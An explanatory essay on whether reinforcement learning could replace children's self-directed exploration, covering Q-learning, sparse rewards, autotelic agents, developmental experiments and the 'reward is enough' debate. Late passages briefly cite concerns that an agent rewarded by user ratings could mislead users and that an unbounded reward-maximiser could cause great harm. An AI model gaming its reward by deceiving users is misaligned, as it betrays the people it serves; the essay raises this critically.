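# Reinforcement learning and children's exploration: goal-setting, reward design and robot fleets

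## How reinforcement learning works and what it would have to replace

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. RL has produced programs that play video games above human level, beat world-class players at chess and Go, and steer balloons through the stratosphere. In each case, a person decided beforehand what counted as success and expressed it as a number.

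Young children learn a great deal by opening cupboards, banging pans and inventing games, without anyone keeping score. In *Exploring Exploration*, an early proposal for testing children and reinforcement learning (RL) agents in the same virtual mazes, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) argue that most human learning probably happens in childhood, with little direct training. Whether RL can replace this kind of learning depends first on how RL works.

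### States, actions, rewards and returns

A kitchen robot whose job is to put a mug in the dishwasher illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. At every step the kitchen is in some *state*, which includes where the robot stands, what its gripper holds, and whether the dishwasher door is open. The robot takes an *action* from a fixed set, such as rolling forward, turning, working the gripper, or pulling. The state changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that its designer has set to 1 at the moment the mug lands in the rack and 0 at every other moment. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action.

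An agent that chased only the next reward would never cross the room, because the first steps all pay 0. RL therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favors reaching a reward sooner. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end.

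The choice of γ can determine whether an agent has a reason to take the shortest route to a reward. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells, with two actions, up and down, and a reward of 1 just past the bottom cell. With γ = 0, only the move that reaches the goal has any value, so an agent further back has no basis for choosing a move. With γ = 1, both moves from the middle cell have the same value, because the agent can still reach the goal after either one. With γ = 0.9, moving down from the middle cell is worth 0.9 and moving up first is worth about 0.73, so the agent takes the shorter route.

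Those last two numbers are *values*. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there, on average, under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, usually written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes that action first. The agent has to estimate these from experience, and one common method, Q-learning, does so by starting every estimate at some number (often 0) and applying this rule after each step:

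Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new symbols are s′, the state the agent has just reached, and η (eta), a learning rate between 0 and 1. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. Each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. When the mug first lands in the rack, the estimate for the final action rises from 0 to 0.5, and the estimate for the action before it stays at 0. On the second success, that earlier estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Credit for the reward moves backwards through the task, one step per success. Other RL methods adjust the policy directly, but they also need some reward to learn from.

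### Exploring and exploiting

Once the robot has estimates, it can *exploit* them by always taking the action with the highest value, which RL researchers call acting greedily. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, illustrates the weakness of this strategy with a trip to the supermarket. A greedy shopper who has found one route takes it every time and never learns whether a shorter one exists. To find out, the shopper has to *explore* other routes and risk a longer trip that day.

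The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it takes a random one. At ε = 0.1 it exploits nine times out of ten. (Accounts differ on a detail. In *Learning to Play* the random draw covers only the other actions. In Murphy's version it covers all of them, so with four actions the best-looking one comes up 92.5% of the time.)

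The ε-greedy rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the value estimates are. In Murphy's example, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent picks the worse action 5% of the time whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. The rule also ignores how often the agent has already tried an action. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, class it as "dithering" and object that it never stops trying an action that experience has shown to be bad.

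### Why random exploration fails when reward is sparse

A reward is *sparse* if it comes only on success and *dense* if it comes for many steps along the way. The mug reward is sparse. Suppose that loading the mug takes ten correct choices in a row, each among four actions, and that one wrong choice ends the attempt with the mug on the floor. The robot has learned nothing yet, every estimate is 0, all actions tie for best, and it picks at random. Its chance of success in one attempt is

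(1/4)^10 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. If an attempt takes a minute, the expected wait for the first success is almost exactly two years of uninterrupted work. A robot that has made all 1,048,576 attempts still has a 37% chance of having failed every time. Each extra choice multiplies the wait by four, so a task with 20 choices would take about two million years.

A robot that gets nine choices right and drops the mug on the tenth earns no reward, just like one that fails at once, so the bracket in the Q-learning rule comes to 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) makes this argument for a standard hard case called the combination lock, where all the values stay at zero until the agent happens on the whole correct sequence. For a lock with two actions and H steps, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives 2^H,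 up to a constant factor, as the minimum number of episodes that ε-greedy needs. The simulated lock in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) had 20 steps, and uniform random exploration had about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the reward.

An agent with bad estimates can do far worse than one with none. If the robot's estimates point the wrong way at every step, then at ε = 0.1 it takes each correct action with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, and ten in a row with a probability of about one in ten quadrillion. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen in a grid world where the agent has 13 steps to reach a goal. With a reward only at the goal, ε-greedy needs on the order of A^H attempts, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps, which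 is the general form of 4^10. Small extra rewards along the shortest path divide the problem into short stretches that ε-greedy handles well. (In the kitchen, a robot acting at random would reach a small reward placed after the first two correct choices about once in 16 attempts.) But if the extra rewards lead to the wrong corner, the agent learns to go there, gets stuck, and again needs exponentially many attempts to find the goal.

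The tasks themselves need not be hard. Osband and colleagues put a boat in the top-left corner of a grid N cells wide and N deep. At each step it sinks one row and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and a chest in the bottom-right corner holds either treasure or a bomb. A boat that steers at random needs 2^N episodes on average to reach the chest and learn what it holds. For N = 50 that is about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper gives "over a quintillion", which is too high by a factor of nearly a thousand). An agent that moves right wherever it has already learned which action does so, and guesses elsewhere, needs at most 50 episodes. Osband and colleagues admit that this strategy is specific to the grid, but it shows that the random boat needs so many episodes because of how it explores.

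Even so, *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) describes ε-greedy as perhaps the most widely adopted exploration strategy. It is easy to implement, and many tasks are easier to explore than a combination lock. Dann and colleagues prove that it learns quickly when helpful rewards come often, or when the choice of action makes little difference to which state comes next. Computation can also make up for a lot of wasted exploration. Kosoy and colleagues point out that the best results on Atari video games at the time often still combined ε-greedy with huge amounts of computation. A robot in a kitchen can't repeat a task millions of times overnight, as a simulated game can.

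### Where the reward and the goal come from

The number for the mug is a *task reward*, also called an extrinsic reward, which a person set because they wanted the mug in the dishwasher. When task reward is sparse, one option is to add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself regardless of the task. The robot might receive a bonus for any action it has rarely tried in its current state, such as opening an unfamiliar drawer, even when no mug is involved. Other versions reward surprising outcomes or influence over what happens next.

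*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for an RL agent as a pair: a compact description of what to reach (a target position, an image, a sentence) and a function that measures progress towards it. A robot whose only reward is an intrinsic one, such as a novelty bonus, has no goal in this sense. In the usual multi-goal set-up, engineers write the list of goals and supply a reward function for each, so a robot can have hundreds of goals without having generated any of them. The paper uses the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes such an agent in a world that contains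 no reward. The agent picks a goal and rewards itself when its own test shows that it has met that goal. A robot that is asked for the mug in the dishwasher is given its goal, but it would be making its own if it came up with "stack three mugs", inspected the stack and scored itself.

The line is less sharp than these definitions suggest. At the start of each training episode, the autotelic agent in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) draws a goal from its own probability distribution, but a person wrote the program that contains the distribution. If a designer lists 50 goals and the robot draws one, the robot has chosen a goal but hardly invented it, and the designer probably deserves most of the credit.

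### Environments that do not run out

The mug task is over when the mug is in the rack. An *open-ended environment* has no fixed final task, and new things worth learning keep appearing in it. "Worth learning" is vague, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to make it exact. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, a word they use broadly enough to cover aircraft designs and the successive skills of an agent, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing everything up to time t, and E for the average over chance. Then:

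- Novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at t, something harder to predict always lies further on.
- Learnable: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows pure static fails on novelty because once the observer has learned its statistics, nothing new appears. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, since the channels so far don't help the observer predict the next one.

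Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A stream of aircraft designs may be novel to a mouse, which can learn nothing from it, and learnable for an alien engineer who finds nothing new in it. For a student of aerospace engineering, it is both novel and learnable. AdA, an agent that learns from a space of 25 billion simulated task variants, stops producing much novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended only up to that horizon. In a kitchen, the artifacts could be the situations that a child or a robot brings about. The definition is still somewhat vague, because which features of a situation are interesting depends on how the observer measures error, and somebody has to choose that measure.

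### Four tests

A child at play does several things at once that RL would have to replace, and an agent could do one of them without the others. We can distinguish them by asking four questions.

1. Does the agent explore well without task reward? Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, describe how to give artificial agents this ability as still an open question. "Well" needs a yardstick, and the most direct one is how far children get in the same environment.
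2. Do its goals come from itself and not from its designer? Both halves of a goal count here, the description and the test for success.
3. Does what it learns help on later tasks? Researchers have not always checked. Kosoy and colleagues observe that they typically judge an exploration method by how fast and how well an agent learns one particular task, and much less by what the agent can then do elsewhere.
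4. How much experience does it need? Psychologists, as Kosoy and colleagues put it, typically measure children's learning over a handful of trials, while RL researchers measure that of curious agents over millions of steps. Raw counts can mislead, however. Lidayan and colleagues trained each of their agents for 1 million steps in a virtual world where children, in 20 minutes at most, took a little over 1,300 actions on average. But the agents started from nothing and the children were 8 to 12 years old, and a fair count has to find some way of including those years.

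## Finding out what children do when no one sets them a task

Developmental psychologists usually study free exploration by giving a child a toy, leaving the child to play for a minute or more, and filming the session. They vary what children see before they play and check whether their play changes. Afterwards they code the film, noting how long the child touched each object, which actions the child tried and in what order. At least one coder normally doesn't know which version of the experiment the child took part in.

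### Toys that leave something to find out

In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) tested 64 preschoolers, aged 4 years 9 months on average, on a red box with two levers that made a toy duck and a straw puppet pop up through the top. With 16 of the children, the experimenter and the child each pressed one lever at the same moment, three times, so the child couldn't tell which lever raised which toy. The other 48 also saw what each lever did by itself. The experimenter then put the red box next to a new yellow one, told the child to go ahead and play, and walked out of sight for 60 seconds.

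Young children usually prefer a new toy. In Schulz and Bonawitz's experiment, most of the 48 children who had seen the levers on a red box work separately reached first for a new yellow box. The 16 who had only seen the levers move together played longer with the red box, and 12 of them pressed each lever separately at least once, which is how to find out what each one does. The 48 were in three comparison groups, designed to rule out other explanations, such as boredom after an extra demonstration or a chance to work the box alone. Two of these groups played longer with the yellow box, and the third divided its time about evenly. The experiment didn't test whether children learned from their play which lever did what.

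Preschoolers also explore more when an object behaves unlike others of its kind. In *Word, thought, and deed*, Schulz, Standing and Bonawitz (2008) found this in four studies of children averaging 4 years old.

A child who fiddles with a two-lever box for long enough will probably press each lever alone by accident. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, make this objection to the earlier work and ask whether preschoolers choose the particular actions that would answer a question. Their yardstick is *expected information gain*, the amount by which an action should reduce uncertainty on average. It can be written as

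EIG(A) = U(now) − Σ P(D | A) · U(after D)

Here A is an action, D is a possible result, and the sum runs over all possible results. U is the uncertainty in bits, −Σ p·log₂ p, where each p is the probability of one hypothesis.

The toy in their experiment was a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Suppose that half of all beads work, and that two beads snapped together have just set off the machine. Either only the left bead works, only the right one does, or both do, each with probability 1/3, so U = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Putting the pair back on the machine gains nothing, because it will light up again in all three cases. Trying the left bead alone gains 0.92 bits on average. Two times in three the machine lights up and two hypotheses remain (1 bit), and one time in three it stays dark, which shows that only the right bead works. If every bead works, taking the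 pair apart gains nothing.

Cook and colleagues tested 60 preschoolers, who were about four and a half on average. Twenty saw all four single beads set off a machine, and 40 saw only two of four do so. All the children then received two new pairs of beads, one that came apart and one that was stuck together, and saw both pairs set off the machine. In a minute of free play, 19 of the 40 children who had seen some beads fail took the loose pair apart and tried each bead by itself. Only one of the 20 who had seen every bead work did this, and 13 of those 20 never pulled the pair apart. All the groups tried about four kinds of action on average, so the children who had seen some beads fail weren't simply more active.

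In a second experiment, 40 other children received only the stuck pair. Nine of the 20 who knew that some beads were duds stood the pair on end, so that one bead touched the machine, and then tried the other end. One of the 20 in the comparison group did so. No adult had shown them this, and Cook and colleagues hadn't thought of it themselves until they saw children do it in a pilot study. (The children were wrong about the machine, which the experimenter worked with a hidden switch. But it was a sensible test for anyone who believed that a bead has to touch the machine to set it off.)

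More than half of the children who had something to find out still never ran the full test. Cook and colleagues expect that this ability will break down when there are more variables or when children already hold strong beliefs about them. Even so, these children adjusted their actions to what they didn't know, which ε-greedy exploration does not do.

### Goals that children make up

*Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) reviews a lot of similar evidence, some of it from infancy. Eleven-month-olds tend to bang a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall and to drop one that seemed to defy gravity. Infants stop exploring in this way if they learn that the wall had an archway.

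But Chu and Schulz think information gain leaves out much of play. A child alone with a box of marbles might roll them across the table, or put the box on top of them to make a car. Children go down slides backwards and try to cross the dining room without touching the floor. They make easy things harder for no evident reason, which an agent that reached its goals with the least effort would never do.

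Chu and Schulz tested whether this happens in a controlled setting by presenting the same jobs to children either as a favour or as a game. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, the highest of which children could reach only by jumping. Another had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. Each of 38 children, aged 4 and 5, did one job after the experimenter asked for help and the other after she suggested playing a game to get the pencil or the stickers.

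In another experiment, children had to find a ball for a ramp toy. The ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or in one of a set of 12 others. A child who starts with the single drawer opens 4.25 drawers on average to find the ball, compared with 9.75 for a child who starts with the set of 12. In the game version, the experimenter offered to hide the ball and asked which set of drawers the child wanted to play with. A similar task used toys with two and eight buttons, one of which played music. In these experiments, the choice that took more effort was to take a pencil from the wall, to go the long way round to the stickers (or hop, or tiptoe), or to pick the larger set.

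| Task and age | Costly choice in the practical version | Costly choice in play |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils, 4–5 years | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Stickers, 4–5 years | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Search, 4–5 years | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Search repeated with new children, 4–5 years | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Search, 3 years | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

The differences for pencils alone and for three-year-olds could both be due to chance. The three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set in both versions, and only 12 of the 29 could say which set was easier to search. Most of the older children could, including most of those who then chose the harder set, so they weren't choosing it by mistake.

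The children chose a way of doing the job that took extra effort, but then did it efficiently. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a detour to the stickers kept to the spiral. A few added further effort that nobody had planned for. One child walked the spiral backwards, and another went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box before setting off again. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour "conditionally rational", meaning that it makes sense given the child's odd goal.

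Chu and Schulz argue that children invent problems for themselves more because it helps them think than because it helps them learn. Rewards and new information are both often sparse, but a child who invents a problem always has something to work on, and working within its constraints may lead to plans the child would not otherwise have made. A child who explored only where information gain looked likely would also miss whatever nobody had reason to expect. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that this explanation is still speculative, since they measured the needless costs children took on but not any benefit from them. In 2024, they and Tenenbaum returned to the subject of goals that people adopt for the sake of the problems those goals pose.

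The results could also mean that the children knew games have awkward rules and did what the word "game" called for. Chu and Schulz doubt this because the children made up different constraints for each task, but the experiments can't rule it out, since they used the language of play throughout. Chu and Schulz also suggest that children may enjoy choosing the difficulty more than the difficulty itself, since few would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. The search experiment has a further weakness. The practical version always came first, and the two choices were not quite the same, because the practical version asked where to look and the game version asked which set to play with.

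The experiments also cover only part of inventing a goal. An adult supplied most of the goal's description and most of its test for success (get the stickers), and the children added conditions on how to get them. The child who put the stickers back and set off again came closest to replacing the adult's goal. Chu and Schulz suspect that children told to do anything they liked would have invented far more, such as sticking the stickers all over the room, but such play is much harder to code.

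### Childhood as a protected period of exploration

Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of 7, while human children, even in foraging societies, don't support themselves until at least 15. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that this long dependence evolved partly because it gives children time to explore. Parents, grandparents and others feed and protect children, so their exploration doesn't have to produce useful results yet. As adults, they exploit what they found out as children. Gopnik thinks the two stages call for different minds, because the focus and self-control that make adults effective also narrow what they notice and consider.

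Gopnik compares this sequence with *simulated annealing*, a search method named after the heating and slow cooling of metal. Suppose a hiker in fog is looking for the highest point in a range of hills. If she only steps uphill, she will stop at the top of the nearest hill (a *local optimum*), even if there is a mountain across the valley. To avoid this, simulated annealing also accepts some downhill steps. In its standard form, it accepts a step that loses height Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts high and falls during the search. It accepts a loss of 1 about 61% of the time at T = 2 and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2, so the search ranges widely at first and then settles. In Gopnik's comparison, young children search at a high temperature, both in what they do and in the explanations they consider, and adults at a low one.

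The best evidence for this comes from tasks in which children do better than adults. In one, a box lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Both age groups start out assuming that single blocks work the box. After seeing evidence that it takes a combination, preschoolers try combinations of new blocks, but adults tend not to. Gopnik's group found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru and the United States. In another task, some blocks earned a reward and others brought a loss, and the rule depended on two features at once. Black striped blocks brought a loss, but white striped and black spotted ones earned a reward. After one loss, adults avoided every block that shared a feature with the one that caused it, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

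Children may do better than adults on these tasks because they know less, not necessarily because they search at a higher temperature. Adults have met many devices activated by a single part, so they reasonably expect another, and the experimenters designed the tasks so that this expectation would mislead them. Colantonio, Bass and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play*, point out that someone without such expectations will explore widely even when choosing every action carefully, because many actions look equally informative.

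When the task is closer to ordinary play, older children seem to explore more broadly than younger ones. Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, watched 105 American children, aged 1 year 10 months to 12 years, play a tablet game in which they fed different foods to monsters. Pelz and Kidd measured how elaborate the play was by running each child's record of actions through a file-compression program, which shrinks a repetitive record much more than a varied one. Play became broader and more efficient with age, which they take as evidence against the idea that people start out curious and become less so.

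A file could grow because children repeat themselves less, switch more or play for longer, and we can't tell which from its size alone. Colantonio and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a simple Markov model, which describes play as a series of moves with fixed probabilities. After each action, a child can *stay* with the same part of the toy, *switch* to another or *end* the session, and each score is the share of moves of that type. A child who stays six times, switches three times and then stops would score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They calculated these scores for 662 play sessions by 432 children aged 3 to 11, pooled from five studies.

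Staying fell with age (a correlation of −0.18) and switching rose (0.16), in line with Pelz and Kidd. These correlations are small, and age accounts for only about 3% of the differences between sessions. The pattern came almost entirely from the two studies with unfamiliar on-screen toys, where the correlations were −0.25 and 0.29. Age made no clear difference to staying or switching when children opened envelopes with small objects inside or clicked for science facts. In the on-screen toy studies, older children also tried more parts of the toys and remembered better how they worked. The results on ending are less clear, because the paper describes older children as stopping sooner with these toys but reports a correlation in the opposite direction.

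*Object exploration is facilitated by the physical and social environment* is a study of ordinary free play among 1- to 4-year-olds in child-care centres. The older children handled objects in less complex ways than the younger ones, possibly because they could choose from more kinds of play and spent more of their time on pretend games and running about.

Tasks with rewards give the hypothesis more support. Colantonio and colleagues describe work by Meder and others (2021), who had children aged 4 to 9 click on squares in a grid to uncover rewards, with similar rewards close together. Random choices became less common with age. But the youngest children were the least efficient at collecting rewards, so their extra exploration didn't help them in the task. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) fitted models of exploration to people across a range of ages and concluded, in the words of their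 title, that "developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization". Stochastic optimization is a family of methods that search using randomness, including simulated annealing. Their finding fits Gopnik's comparison as a description of how exploration changes with age. It would take other evidence to show that the early randomness is useful, or that childhood evolved to make room for it.

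Colantonio and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because the tasks differ. Younger children look more exploratory in tasks where adult expectations hinder exploration, or where they choose at random because working out the best choice is too hard for them. With a toy whose buttons are in plain view, nobody has strong expectations and a well-directed search is broad, so older children explore more. This explanation seems plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

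Gopnik accepts that adults do better on almost all laboratory tasks. She says this is because experiments nearly always set a goal, and adults are better at pursuing goals. She may be right, but this explanation makes her hypothesis hard to test, since an adult advantage counts against it only when the task sets no goal. The evolutionary part of her argument rests mainly on evidence that species with longer childhoods tend to have larger brains for their size and rely more on learning, though she notes that large brains might simply take longer to grow. The most direct evidence about protection comes from young rats. Unlike adults, they approach a signal that predicts a shock, especially when their mother is present. Researchers have since found that a parent's presence has a similar effect on preschoolers.

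### What children take from other people

Children also get many of their goals and methods from other people. When they copy someone using a complicated tool, they often include steps that do nothing, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. Gopnik argues that they are making a reasonable guess about what the adult means to teach. How much they copy depends on whether they understand the mechanism and whether the adult's action looked deliberate. They copy more when the demonstrator is still in the room and when the steps are arbitrary enough to be part of a ritual. According to Chu and Schulz, children are especially likely to copy needless steps in playful settings. Some of the odd constraints in children's play may therefore come from other people, as the rules of hopscotch do.

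Teaching can also limit exploration. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy after one of four introductions. An adult taught them one of its functions, began to teach them but broke off, showed them the same function without seeming to know the toy, or showed them nothing. Children who got the full lesson then played almost exclusively with the function they had been shown, while the others explored more broadly. Bonawitz and colleagues see this as a drawback of learning quickly from a helpful teacher. If someone who knows the toy demonstrates one function and stops, a child can reasonably conclude that there is little else to find.

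Adults also shaped all of the experiments on free play. They picked the toys, decided what the children would see first, and told them to play. Before leaving the room, the experimenter in the bead study said she wondered what made the machine go. Children in every group heard this, so it can't explain why the groups behaved differently, but it means the question was not entirely the children's own. Self-direction is a matter of degree in children, as it is in artificial agents, and an agent that received nothing from people would be learning under conditions no child has faced.

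### Who took part

Most of the evidence comes from a narrow group of children. Schulz and Bonawitz recruited mainly at a science museum, where they note that children are particularly likely to explore, and most of their participants were white and middle class. Cook and colleagues recruited at two Boston museums, and Chu and Schulz recruited visitors to a city children's museum, about 70% of whom were white. All the children in the five pooled studies lived in the United States or Britain. Colantonio and colleagues warn that culture affects how children explore, and that children from more stressful backgrounds may explore differently.

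The groups were also small. Nine of 20 children (45%) stood the stuck beads on end, but with so few children the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. Both the lever study and the bead study measured only one minute of play with a toy that an adult had chosen, so they are weak evidence of how a child would spend a free afternoon.

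## Deciding what a reward can express

An RL agent can stand in for a playing child only if some reward would lead it to do what the child does. RL researchers have claimed that an agent that maximises almost any reward in a rich enough world will become intelligent along the way. They have also claimed that any goal can be expressed as a reward, which they call the *reward hypothesis*. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because an agent could in principle pick up every ability a child has and still have no way to represent some of the child's games.

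### The case that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, four DeepMind researchers (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) give the strongest statement of the claim about abilities. They propose that intelligence and all its related abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn much reward, the robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where things are, predict mess from what people say, and persuade young children to make less of it. So it needs perception, memory, language and social intelligence, though nobody has rewarded any of these separately.

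The argument has three steps. First, reward is hard to get in a rich environment without such abilities. Second, an agent that gets a lot of reward must therefore have them. Third, an agent that keeps improving its reward by trial and error will eventually acquire whatever abilities the environment keeps requiring. The first two steps are close to true by definition, but the third is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues present it as one.

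If Silver and colleagues are right, the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that received a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company to collect pebbles. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and how to balance attack and defence in Go from a reward given only at the end of each game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). But Go has fixed rules and a clear result, and they accept that their examples are far narrower than the natural world.

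TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim that reward is enough so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says that Silver and colleagues' paper repeats it without offering specific evidence. The charge of vagueness has some merit, because any behaviour fits some reward if we can choose the reward after seeing the behaviour. Silver and colleagues agree that this would be trivial, and say they are making the stronger claim that many abilities would come from one simple reward that nobody designed to produce them.

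That version is harder to apply to children. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), Gopnik describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado, picked it up and turned it over, and much of what he did got no food into his mouth. A reward for eating explains this badly. An intrinsic reward for finding out what spoons do explains it better, but someone would have to define that reward, and the definition would provide most of the explanation.

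Imitation is another case that seems hard to explain by reward, since a child who copies appears to be following an example. Silver and colleagues treat other people as part of the environment, and speculate that an agent would learn to imitate them because doing so brings more reward. A baby watching its mother has no record of her muscle movements, so it has to work out how her body corresponds to its own and which of her actions are worth copying.

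In 2025 Sutton, one of the four, went further and claimed that children learn from experience and not by imitation. Taken literally, this conflicts with evidence that children copy even the useless steps in a demonstration. The claim is easier to defend if "imitation" means training on a record of the correct actions, which is how engineers train many robots, because children have no such record.

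### How long it takes and who supplies the reward

Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. The combination lock is one where simple methods fail. They reply that a good agent would also learn to predict future reward, to predict what it will observe next, and to use what it sees others do, all of which give it feedback when no reward comes. This is reasonable, but it makes success depend much more on the learning method, which the hypothesis leaves open. A child has only a few years to learn, so knowing that an agent would learn eventually is not much help.

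Some of what a child knows may also come from evolution. Silver and colleagues argue that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. They suggest that evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that trial-and-error learning, driven by an intrinsic reward, may explain how it develops into an adult's. They think learning plays a larger part relative to evolution as lives get longer and environments richer, but they don't quantify this. An agent built to replace a child's learning would need a substitute for whatever evolution supplied, including the intrinsic reward.

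An engineer also can't derive that reward from evolution's measure of success. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that evolution selects for reproduction, while animals respond to hunger, thirst, pain and company. We can describe a squirrel as maximising its survival, but that doesn't help anyone design a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. Vamplew and colleagues also find the pebble collector alarming, because an agent that pursued pebbles without limit might do great harm to get them.

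Silver and Sutton gave the case its current form in "The Era of Experience". Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes the paper as an excerpt from *Designing an Intelligence*, a forthcoming MIT Press book. According to *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect four changes from today's systems, which learn mostly from human data. Agents will learn from long streams of experience rather than short conversations, act directly in their environment, and plan in terms of their own experience, not just in human terms. Their rewards will come from what happens in the environment rather than from people's prior judgement.

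People would still influence the reward. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts its reward function in response to user feedback, adding some measures and dropping others as the user's goals change. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* goes further, saying that agents should design their own reward functions that change over time. An agent that did this would come close to inventing goals, as children do. The agent TechTalks describes is still following its user's goals, even if it fills in some details of the reward function.

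Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that the paper leaves the problem of designing its reward function unsolved. Sleep measurements and user ratings could both go into a reward, but listing them doesn't specify a function that would be good for the user if an agent maximised it. An agent rewarded for user ratings may do as well by misleading its user as by helping.

The closest thing to an answer to Byrnes is the safety argument in Silver and Sutton's paper. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they suggest that agents in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust, that user feedback could refine the reward, and that slow processes such as medical studies would hold back reckless progress. But an agent has a reason to correct a consequence only if its reward already counts that consequence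 as bad, or if a user notices and complains. The argument therefore assumes part of what Byrnes thinks is missing.

### One number for several aims

Vamplew and colleagues mainly object to making the reward a single number. They think an agent with competing aims should receive a separate reward for each, as a list (a *vector*), and decide how to trade them off. One number can represent a weighted combination of aims, as Silver and colleagues had said, but a weighted sum can't select every sensible compromise.

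Suppose that a kitchen robot can work in three ways, which score as follows out of 10:

| Way of working | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 10 | 0 |
| Dawdling | 0 | 10 |
| Steady | 4 | 4 |

A designer who judges the robot by its weaker score will want it to work steadily, which scores 4 for both speed and care. Rushing scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, and dawdling scores the reverse. If the reward gives speed a weight w between 0 and 1 and care a weight 1 − w, rushing earns 10w, dawdling earns 10(1 − w), and steady work earns 4. Either rushing or dawdling always earns at least 5, so no weight makes the robot choose steady work.

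The example rules out only weighted sums, though. A single number could still work if the designer rewarded the robot once, at the end of the day, with the lower of its two scores. Steady work would get a reward of 4 and the others would get 0. The robot, or whatever gives the reward, would have to keep track of both scores throughout the day.

The biological evidence seems to me-too little to settle the matter.

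Vamplew and colleagues observe that food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, and that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. They conclude that these drives cannot be traded off at a fixed rate. But a single reward can depend on the state, which can include how hungry the animal is.

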